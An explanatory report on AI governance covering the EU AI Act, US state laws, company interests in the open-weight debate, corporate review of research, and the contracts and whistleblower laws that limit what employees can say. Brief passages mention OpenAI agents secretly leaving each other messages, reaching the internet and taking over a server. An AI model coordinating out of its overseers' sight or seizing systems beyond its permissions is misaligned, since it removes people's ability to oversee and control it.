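The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Every developer must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model's weights are open. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they are in this group. Companies send most of their test results and incident reports to the regulator privately, so it learns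 much more than the public does.

Illinois has passed a law that adds outside audits. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October.

Congress could override these state laws. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately leaked in late 2026. It would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants stronger outside pressure on AI companies, concluded that it would undo most of the laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic said it would rewrite the restrictions on states and let them set standards for evaluators, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. The bill was still a draft, so the state laws remained in place.

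### What only employees see

Staff at OpenAI knew in May that agents were leaving each other messages and had reached the internet. No outside evaluator could see this, and the public heard about it only after the attack on Hugging Face. If an employee had spoken up in June, outsiders would have had a warning they could not have gotten by testing a finished model.

Evaluators need employees too, because they don't know which of a company's millions of files to open. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety researchers.

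Even METR's study of Anthropic relied partly on what staff were willing to tell it. In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that, on average, it made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People often misjudge their own productivity, and outsiders who can't watch them work have few ways to correct the estimate.

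## Company interests and control over research

Much of the evidence about open and closed models comes from companies that make money from one kind or the other. These companies also decide which of their employees' findings to publish.

### What each company gains

A company that sells access to a closed model loses business when a free model can do the same job. Many hosts can offer Kimi K3, and competition between them should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If the government restricted K3, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could probably charge more for their own models. Anthropic has a large financial interest in its prices. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and in July it was preparing to sell shares to the public, Axios reported. Some administration officials suspect that it warns about open models to hold back competitors, according to *A Backlash Against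 Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. In the same article, Vishal Misra, vice dean of computing and AI at Columbia University's engineering school, said that Anthropic's warnings frighten the public and that this fear helps it get favourable regulations.

Nvidia sells chips to both open and closed developers, but it is better off with many customers than with a few. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that many small builders need chips everywhere, while a few closed laboratories need them in only a few places. A few huge buyers can also bargain harder over prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the July letter against restrictions. Amodei's alternative includes tighter controls on chips, which would reduce Nvidia's sales but cost Anthropic very little.

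Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving away its Llama models undercut companies that sell models but did not hurt its business, according to the editorial. In August 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked the government to ease restrictions on training data, which he said put American developers of open models at a disadvantage, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that he also wanted to keep the export controls on advanced chips. Looser data rules would save Meta money, and the chip controls mainly burden its Chinese rivals.

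Each of these positions suits the company that holds it. This is weaker evidence of self-interest than it seems, because critics can nearly always find a matching interest once they know a company's position. If Nvidia had opposed open models, critics could have said that it wanted to please its biggest customers, the closed laboratories.

### How OpenAI and Meta changed course

OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019, but from 2020 it sold GPT-3 only as a service. In 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about open models. That August the company published gpt-oss, and in July 2026 it signed the letter in defence of open weights.

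OpenAI's public statements changed more than its products did, and its flagship models stayed closed throughout. By the time it published gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Moonshot had open models that did about as well on biology, so keeping gpt-oss closed would have protected little revenue and prevented little misuse. The letter also didn't oblige OpenAI to publish anything else. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that both OpenAI and Anthropic had talked with the Trump administration about possible restrictions on Chinese developers of open models. So the two companies may have been closer on policy than their opposite decisions about the letter suggest.

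Meta published the weights of its Llama series for years. In a public letter in July 2025, Zuckerberg suggested that Meta would think carefully about what to release openly, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*. Meta switched to closed models after it reorganised its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open model that runs on a laptop, alongside a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Zuckerberg also promised to release the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2. He said Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that the new division was up and running (Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*).

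Three weeks later, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 but wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 15 October, it published the weights of version 1.2 under a new name, Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The company had given this model extra safety training because people would run it without the controls on Meta's own services. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder models on those services.

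Meta now gives away an older model and sells access to better ones, much as OpenAI does. A company that cared only about revenue would do this, since it makes sense to give away what others already offer free. A company that cared about misuse and held back only its most capable models would do the same. On one coding test in Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and Kimi K3 scored 85, so in coding at least, the release probably gave attackers little that they couldn't already download. To tell the two motives apart, we would need a case where they conflict, such as a dangerous model that earns nothing or a harmless one that is very profitable. It would be good evidence of a commercial motive if Meta kept a harmless, profitable model closed while telling the public that it was too dangerous to release.

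### How much to discount a claim

An argument can be correct even if the person making it stands to profit. For example, downloaded weights cannot be recalled, and anyone can check this regardless of Anthropic's financial interests. Kevin Bryan, an associate professor at the University of Toronto who studies innovation, made the same point in the Journal's article: "Once the model's out, that's it."

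A company's interests matter much more when people have to take its word for something, such as the result of an internal test. It then helps to ask how likely the company would have been to make the same claim if it were false.

A company's admission can be much stronger evidence than its boast, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose we start out thinking that each claim is as likely to be true as false. The company would make a claim it profits from 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false, perhaps because its staff misread an ambiguous test. Hearing that claim should raise our confidence in it from 50% to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). The company would make a claim that hurts it 30% of the time if the claim were true and 3% of the time if it were false. Hearing that claim should raise our confidence from 50% to about 91% (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.03)).

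The Z.ai staff who helped write the November framework wanted stricter treatment of open models, even though this would make it harder for their own employer to release models.

It isn't always obvious which claims hurt a company, though. Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large parts of office work, which sounds like bad publicity for an AI company. David Sacks called this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). If Sacks is right, the warning serves Anthropic's interest, because strict rules would be harder on smaller rivals. If he is wrong, Amodei is saying something unwelcome that does his company some harm. We can't tell from the warning alone whether Sacks is right.

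A shared interest also can't explain why companies behave differently. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell access to closed models, but only Anthropic refused to sign the letter. It may believe more strongly that open models are dangerous, or care less about its popularity among developers. Anthropic is also not entirely consistent in applying its principles. In June, when the US government's order took Fable 5 offline, it made the letter's argument on its own behalf, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026).

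### Why employees often agree with their employer

If most of Anthropic's staff say that open models are dangerous, there are at least three possible reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart.

Employees may have agreed with their company before they joined it. Someone who thinks everybody should be able to download the best models is more likely to apply to Hugging Face than to Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, clearly chose his employer for its mission. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he recalls that he had devoted his life to something close to that mission before the company existed, and that he stayed up all night writing about OpenAI when its founders announced it.

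Employees may also have been persuaded by the work itself. They see test results and logs that outsiders don't, and someone who has watched a model explain how to modify a virus may have good reason to worry about publishing its weights. But colleagues can also persuade them without evidence. Brundage writes that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation when you work closely with its people every day. He also thought people in the industry found it easier to feel that powerful AI was close. He didn't know why, because in 2024 the laboratories' internal models were not much better than the ones they were selling.

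Employees may also disagree but keep quiet because they fear losing their job, their shares or a promotion. Seeing a critical colleague lose influence may be enough to keep them quiet, even if nobody threatens them.

If employees already agreed when they applied, a thousand of them saying the same thing tells us mostly about whom the company attracts. If evidence persuaded them, their agreement is worth a lot, even when they can't show us the evidence. If they are afraid, it is worth almost nothing. Researchers could try to separate the three:

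| Test | If they agreed before joining | If the work persuaded them | If they fear the cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare what they said before and after joining | Their view stays the same | Their view moves towards the employer's | They adopt the employer's view in public or go quiet |
| Compare an anonymous survey with signed statements | The two match | The two match | The anonymous answers are more critical |
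| Compare what they say before and after they move to a neutral employer | Their view stays the same | Their view mostly stays the same | They become more critical soon after leaving |
| Watch what they say when the employer reverses its position | Most keep their old view | They change if they learn something new | Their public statements change quickly and their private ones don't |

All of these tests are imperfect. The staff who disagreed most may have left before the survey, and people on a team of four may not believe that a survey is anonymous. Former employees aren't typical of those who stay, and their contracts may still limit what they say. Some also move to a rival with its own interests. Jan Leike, for example, said that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and went to Anthropic, which benefits when OpenAI looks careless.

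Brundage's departure is a weak version of the third test. He criticised OpenAI's limits on publishing and wrote in a post that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AI as capable as people. But he thought OpenAI's leaders would agree with that, and he still recommended working there. This suggests he hadn't been hiding a very different opinion. However, he was still an employee when he published the post, and he thanked Altman for comments on earlier drafts, according to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*.

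Meta would be a good case for the last test, since its position on open models changed twice in about a year while most of its staff presumably stayed. If its researchers praised open weights before the first change, defended closed models after it, and praised open weights again in August 2026, Meta's hiring choices would not easily explain the pattern. Pressure, or at least a habit of deferring to company leaders, would seem more likely.

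Guillaume Princen of Anthropic said that open-weight models carry more risk "by definition". This goes further than Amodei's own statement, so Princen probably wasn't just afraid of contradicting his chief executive. He may have held this view before joining or been persuaded of it at work. Yoav Artzi praised open models even though he works for Google DeepMind, but his post at Cornell makes him less dependent on Google. The Z.ai staff mentioned above asked for stricter treatment of their own products. So at least some employees don't simply repeat what suits their employer. But these few people chose to speak publicly, so we can't infer what their colleagues think or how many stay silent.

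### Google's "sensitive topics"

There is better evidence that companies control what their researchers publish. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (December 2020) reported that Google had introduced an extra review that year for papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. The sensitive topics also included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Google already checked papers for trade secrets, so the new review had another purpose. According to an internal page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

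In at least three cases Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The full Reuters report, which appeared as Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), describes what happened to several papers:

- One was about the software that recommends videos and articles. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though he or she added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, and had mentioned YouTube, which Google owns. The published version said that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and the authors removed all references to Google products.
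- Another paper, on understanding a foreign language, softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked for it, according to one source.
- A third showed that AI models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. It took more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers. The authors removed a discussion of how this could break copyright or European privacy law, and Google published the rest.

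Readers could still learn about the problem from the third paper, and lawyers at any company would hesitate to let its staff write that its products might be illegal. The change to the first paper is more worrying because it affected what readers would learn about a possible harm.

Jeff Dean, a senior vice president at Google, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three known cases are few by comparison, but Reuters could count only those that staff told it about, and the review may also have discouraged people from starting a study. Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist at Google, said that blocking work for reasons unrelated to good peer review would amount to serious censorship.

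Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Mitchell, left the same month. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on language models. Google says it accepted her resignation. Dean objected that the paper dwelt on harms and didn't discuss work under way to reduce them. Reuters couldn't determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

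### Delays at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company wanted to protect its edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Managers sometimes held papers back for up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that the policy had changed.

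The scientists also said that DeepMind withheld research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind reportedly blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid appearing hostile. A company's control over publication can therefore protect its rivals' reputations too, which in this case could make the whole industry look better.

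A six-month delay matters more in AI than in most sciences, because a company may have replaced the model by the time people read about its flaws. Google was also late to publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document that explains how it built and tested the model. It released the model in March 2025 and published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Until then, customers could use the model but couldn't read how Google had tested it.

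Restrictions like these also affect who works at DeepMind. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and some staff left for that reason. Those who stay will tend to mind less. A later survey of DeepMind's staff might therefore find little resentment, even though the restrictions had driven people out.

### Departures from OpenAI

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He gave several reasons, without ranking them. One was that so many people reviewed the company's publications from so many angles that he couldn't publish on all the subjects he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but for him the limits had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased and to seem less biased, because people often dismiss a company's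 warnings about AI as hype. OpenAI offered him money, computing power and early access to models for his new work, but he hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence.

This is credible evidence that the limits were tight, since Brundage knew the policy well and wasn't trying to hurt the company. But he gave no example of a paper OpenAI had blocked. A year earlier, Altman had criticised even a member of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that was implicitly critical of the company.

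Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025. Sources told the magazine WIRED that he wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team also left. WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred positive results.

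Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that it was also "an actor in the world" and that people therefore "expected [it] to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should help solve the problems its researchers find, or that a company should be more careful than a university about what it publishes. The second reading is close to what Cunningham complained about. OpenAI's spokesman denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

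Chatterji reportedly answers to Chris Lehane, the executive in charge of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. An executive responsible for the company's reputation has a reason to prefer good news, whatever he thinks of research. The team later reported that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may well be right, but outsiders can't know whether a finding that AI had eliminated many workers' jobs would have passed review as easily.

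Cunningham went to METR, which doesn't sell AI models, so his complaint doesn't obviously benefit his new employer. But most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from anonymous sources and two internal messages, and nobody has published the studies that OpenAI allegedly held back.

### Good reasons to review research

If a company let its staff publish whatever they liked, competitors would soon learn its trade secrets. The internal designs of OpenAI's models are among its most closely guarded secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic keeps its own designs even from METR.

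Security is another reason. A paper on a new jailbreak can help attackers if it comes out before the developer has a fix, and a paper on a better training method can help others build a dangerous model sooner. Delaying such a paper has much the same advantage as keeping weights private. Reviewers inside the company can also catch mistakes that outsiders would miss, because they know how the system works. If Dean was right that Gebru's paper ignored relevant work, his complaint was reasonable. But a journal reviewer would normally ask for another paragraph, which is much milder than an order not to publish.

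OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz. This is a useful test of whether a company has a good reason to restrict research. Removing YouTube's name from a paper on recommendations would probably fail the test, since it is public knowledge that YouTube recommends videos. Withholding a detail of Gemini's design would pass, but blocking a comparison because Gemini did badly would clearly fail.

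The test is harder to apply when a paper contains both secret information and material that would embarrass the company. A manager can sincerely object to publishing the secret information and also be glad to have the embarrassing material removed.

### How true papers can mislead

Review can distort what the public knows even if no one publishes anything false.

Suppose a company's economists do 40 sound studies of how AI affects different occupations. Twenty find that workers gain and 20 find that they lose. The company approves 18 of the favourable studies and six of the unfavourable ones for publication. Someone who reads all 24 published papers will see that 75% report gains, although only half of the 40 studies did. Checking each paper for errors won't reveal this selection, because each paper is correct.

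Companies don't publish the rates at which they approve favourable and unfavourable studies for publication. A reader who knew these rates could calculate how many studies of each kind were submitted for approval. If a company approved 90% of favourable studies and 30% of unfavourable ones, then 18 favourable and 6 unfavourable published papers would imply 20 submissions of each kind.

Now suppose that the economists learn which results cause trouble and stop starting the studies most likely to produce them:

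| | Before the economists adapt | After they adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable studies completed | 20 | 20 |
| Unfavourable studies completed | 20 | 10 |
| Favourable studies published | 18 | 18 |
| Unfavourable studies published | 6 | 3 |
| Unfavourable studies blocked | 14 | 7 |
| Published studies that report gains | 75% | 86% |

The company now blocks half as many unfavourable studies, but the public record is more misleading than before. A company whose researchers avoid whole subjects could therefore truthfully say that it rarely blocks papers. For the same reason, we can't learn much about the total effect of Google's review from the three known cases there.

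If a company publicly listed every study it started before anyone knew the results, outsiders could see which ones went unpublished, though not which ones researchers never proposed. Outsiders with access to a model can run some of the missing studies themselves, but for an unreleased model they depend on what the company lets its staff and invited evaluators publish.

The same bias can affect what closed developers report about open models. If Anthropic's researchers had found GLM-5.3 harmless, the company would have had less reason to report it. CAISI doesn't sell models, so its broad agreement with Anthropic about GLM-5.3 is better evidence than a second Anthropic study would have been.

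## Contracts, equity and whistleblower law

A company can block papers its researchers write as part of their job. It can also use contracts to limit what they say in their own name, sometimes long after they have left.

### What employees sign

Almost everyone who works at a leading AI company signs a confidentiality agreement, a promise not to disclose the company's non-public information, whether or not it makes the company look bad. If someone at OpenAI had told a journalist in June 2026 that agents were leaving each other messages on an internal server, they would probably have broken such an agreement, even without criticizing the company.

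A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when the criticism reveals nothing secret. For example, an engineer may break the clause by saying publicly that her employer was wrong to sign a contract with an army, even if she learned of the contract from a newspaper.

A non-disparagement clause stops people from calling the company reckless. A confidentiality agreement alone allows that criticism but stops them from giving the evidence, so their warning sounds vague.

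Pay matters as well. AI companies pay their staff partly in equity (shares or similar rights), which usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over about four years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. Vested shares can also be hard to sell if the company isn't listed on a stock exchange. Staff then have to wait for a sale that the company organises, and the company may decide who takes part. Some contracts let the company cancel vested shares.

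A contract can also make it harder to change employers. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete terms in Britain to keep some departing staff from working for rivals for six months to a year, on full pay. Such terms are unenforceable in California. Non-compete terms don't forbid criticism, but a researcher considering a dispute with Google knows that some start-ups won't hold a job open for a year.

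### What an employee could lose

Suppose an engineer at an unlisted company receives shares worth $2 million, which vest in four equal yearly instalments. She criticises the company in public, and if she still works there, it dismisses her. The value of the shares doesn't change.

| When she speaks | Vested | Unvested | Loss on ordinary terms | Loss if the company cancels vested shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
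| After six months | $0 | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| After two years | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| After four years | $2 million | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
| After leaving, having worked for two years | $1 million | $0 | $0 | $1 million |

Each year, an employee on ordinary vesting terms has less to lose by speaking out, and once she has left she can't lose any shares by doing so. If the company can cancel vested shares, what she could lose doesn't shrink over time, so the people who have been there longest, and probably know most, have as much to lose as a newcomer.

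The company may never use this power. But if she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will, speaking after four years has an expected cost of $200,000 (0.1 × $2 million), and the $2 million may be most of what she owns. If the company only excludes her from share sales, she still has $2 million on paper but can't use it to pay a lawyer.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. People who refused to sign, or who broke their promise, risked losing all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

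Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions, and Altman had signed some of those documents. He may not have read every clause before signing. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI apologised and told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the ban on criticising the company, except where the company had promised not to criticise them either.

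OpenAI isn't known to have cancelled anyone's equity for speaking, but the threat alone may have been enough to make people sign and keep quiet. The silence of former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints. Outsiders couldn't know to discount that silence at the time, because the people who had signed couldn't say so.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the company's own agreements that July, after people on the forum LessWrong asked about them. He wrote there that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said anyone who had signed such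 terms was free to reveal them, and Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's, since nobody risked losing shares they had already earned. But McCandlish's promise covered safety concerns, and people can disagree about what counts as one. A former employee who thought Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of open models to protect its prices might reasonably have wondered whether the promise covered her.

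### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Several signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

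1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
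4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the concern have failed.

The last request is the most demanding for companies because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then publish something she had promised to keep secret. The other requests would leave most of the confidentiality agreement in place.

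Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer also noted that the agreements may explain why the signatories said so little. A reader of a vague warning can't tell whether the author has no evidence or isn't allowed to share it.

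OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and it created a hotline for staff to raise concerns anonymously. The hotline partly meets the second request, but a company hotline doesn't by itself send concerns to anyone outside the company.

### The clause at Google DeepMind

Google is publicly traded, so its staff can easily sell vested shares. The dispute in Britain in autumn 2026 was about the ban on criticism itself.

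In 2024, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, signed a confidentiality agreement that contained the ban. He says he raised the ban in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing changed. He resigned in early October over Google's military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned for similar reasons, and her last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026).

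The next day the BBC published an interview with Liguori, who criticised Google even though she said her contract in principle banned her from doing so for as long as she lived (IBTimes UK, *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*). She also said that colleagues feared for their careers: "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak" (IBTimes UK, *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*). On the same day Kirsch posted the clause on X and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. In another post, he wrote that such contracts made staff scared to speak about AI safety as well as war (quoted in Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*).

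Liguori, who had worked on routing electricity through power grids, objected to two contracts that the press had already covered, a cloud deal with the Israeli government and a classified agreement with the Pentagon. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS, 2026) quotes her as saying that the danger lies in "a specific human choice" to integrate AI without red lines. Superintelligent AI was not her main worry. Her complaint had little to do with secrets, so a confidentiality agreement would hardly have stopped her from making it. The non-disparagement clause was the obstacle, but a weak one in her case, since she had helped organise a demonstration outside Google's London office in February, while she still worked for the company.

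Her interview led other British staff to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. The Washington Post reviewed one of the contracts and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation by the company. One said that the public deserves to know about the technology and often learns of its harms only from staff, NDTV reports.

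On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the ban ends when they leave. This produced three different situations:

| Who | What the contract forbids | What Google has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff with the old clause | Criticism now and for life | Not to enforce the ban once they leave |
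| Former staff with the old clause | Criticism for life | Not to enforce the ban |
| New hires | Criticism while they work there | Nothing more, because the ban ends when they leave |

Staff also asked Google to delete the clause from existing contracts, but the company didn't say whether it would amend them, IBTimes UK reports. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* points out that promising not to use a clause isn't the same as deleting it. Later executives might decide to enforce it against a former employee who did the company real damage. A court might hold Google to its promise, but few people would want to go to court to find out.

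No later change to the old contracts has become public, and Google isn't known to have taken legal action against Liguori or Kirsch. The company says it encourages open dialogue about safety, gives staff dedicated channels for raising concerns and has strict rules against retaliation.

### How an unenforceable clause can silence people

IBTimes UK reported that one DeepMind employee doubted the lifetime ban would hold up in court and thought that, if it wouldn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

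Google may not have intended this. Companies copy contract terms from one year to the next, and McCandlish described Anthropic's old clauses as standard and routine. But a clause can frighten people even if its author didn't mean it to. Most engineers aren't lawyers, and the contract that Kirsch posted apparently didn't mention the exceptions in the law. To learn their rights, they would have to pay a lawyer, who might only be able to say that the company would probably lose.

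Winning in court can also be expensive. Suppose a former employee is sure she would win but thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will sue, and that defending herself would cost £100,000 she couldn't recover. Her expected cost of speaking is then £5,000, and she may also worry for a year. If her warning is useful, almost all the benefit goes to other people. She might therefore keep quiet even though the clause is unenforceable and society would be better off if she spoke.

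Someone with savings, no dependants and no wish to work in the industry again can ignore a clause like this more easily than a parent on a work visa can. The critics who speak are therefore not a representative sample of those who would like to.

### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws protect workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to certain people. They differ a great deal on both points.

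| Law | Who can use it | Which concerns it covers | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers in general | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage, miscarriages of justice, cover-ups | The employer or a regulator; the public on stricter conditions |
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company who can investigate |
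| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The employer or an authority; the public on stricter conditions |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law on AI, failures to respond to serious dangers, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology | Regulators, Congress, and people in the company who can investigate |

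Section 43J of the British act makes any term in a worker's agreement void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. This applies to confidentiality agreements and bans on criticism, even if, like Google's clause, they contain no exception. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of the problems listed in the law. If she goes outside the company, to a regulator or newspaper, she must also reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true. If she goes to a newspaper, she also can't do it for personal gain, and she must normally have already told her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

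California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also forbids developers of frontier models to use contracts to stop covered staff from reporting catastrophic risks, or to punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A member of OpenAI's safety staff who saw agents take over a server in June 2026 would have had to argue that this pointed to a danger on that scale. SB 53 wouldn't have protected a product manager who saw the same thing, and neither employee could have relied on it to go to the press.

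EU whistleblower law has covered reports about the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report that a company illegally skipped a required test, for example, or got around the purpose of the rules without clearly breaking them. They can go public if the authorities don't act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. Britain has left the EU, so the law doesn't help DeepMind's staff in London.

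Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. Its most important provision would protect a worker who reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. Workers couldn't waive this protection by contract. The bill doesn't appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

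### Lawful dangers and plain opinions

The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter worried about conduct that is dangerous but legal. British law can protect someone who reports such conduct, because a danger to health or safety counts even if nobody has broken a law. But the danger must already exist or be "likely", and the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled in *Kraus v Penna* in 2003 that "likely" means more probable than not. A researcher who sees a 5% chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic might fail this test, though she could argue that a 5% chance of a pandemic already endangers people. SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe there is a substantial danger, which may suit her case better, but it protects her only if assessing such risks is part of her job.

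Opinions get much less protection. Suppose a DeepMind researcher says publicly that closed models are no safer than open ones and that Google pretends otherwise to protect its revenue. She may have broken the old clause by criticising Google, but she hasn't reported a crime or specific danger. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) the Court of Appeal held that a protected disclosure must contain enough facts to tend to show one of the problems on the list. Her remark probably doesn't, so section 43J wouldn't help her. The other laws in the table wouldn't either, since they all cover reports of specific violations or dangers.

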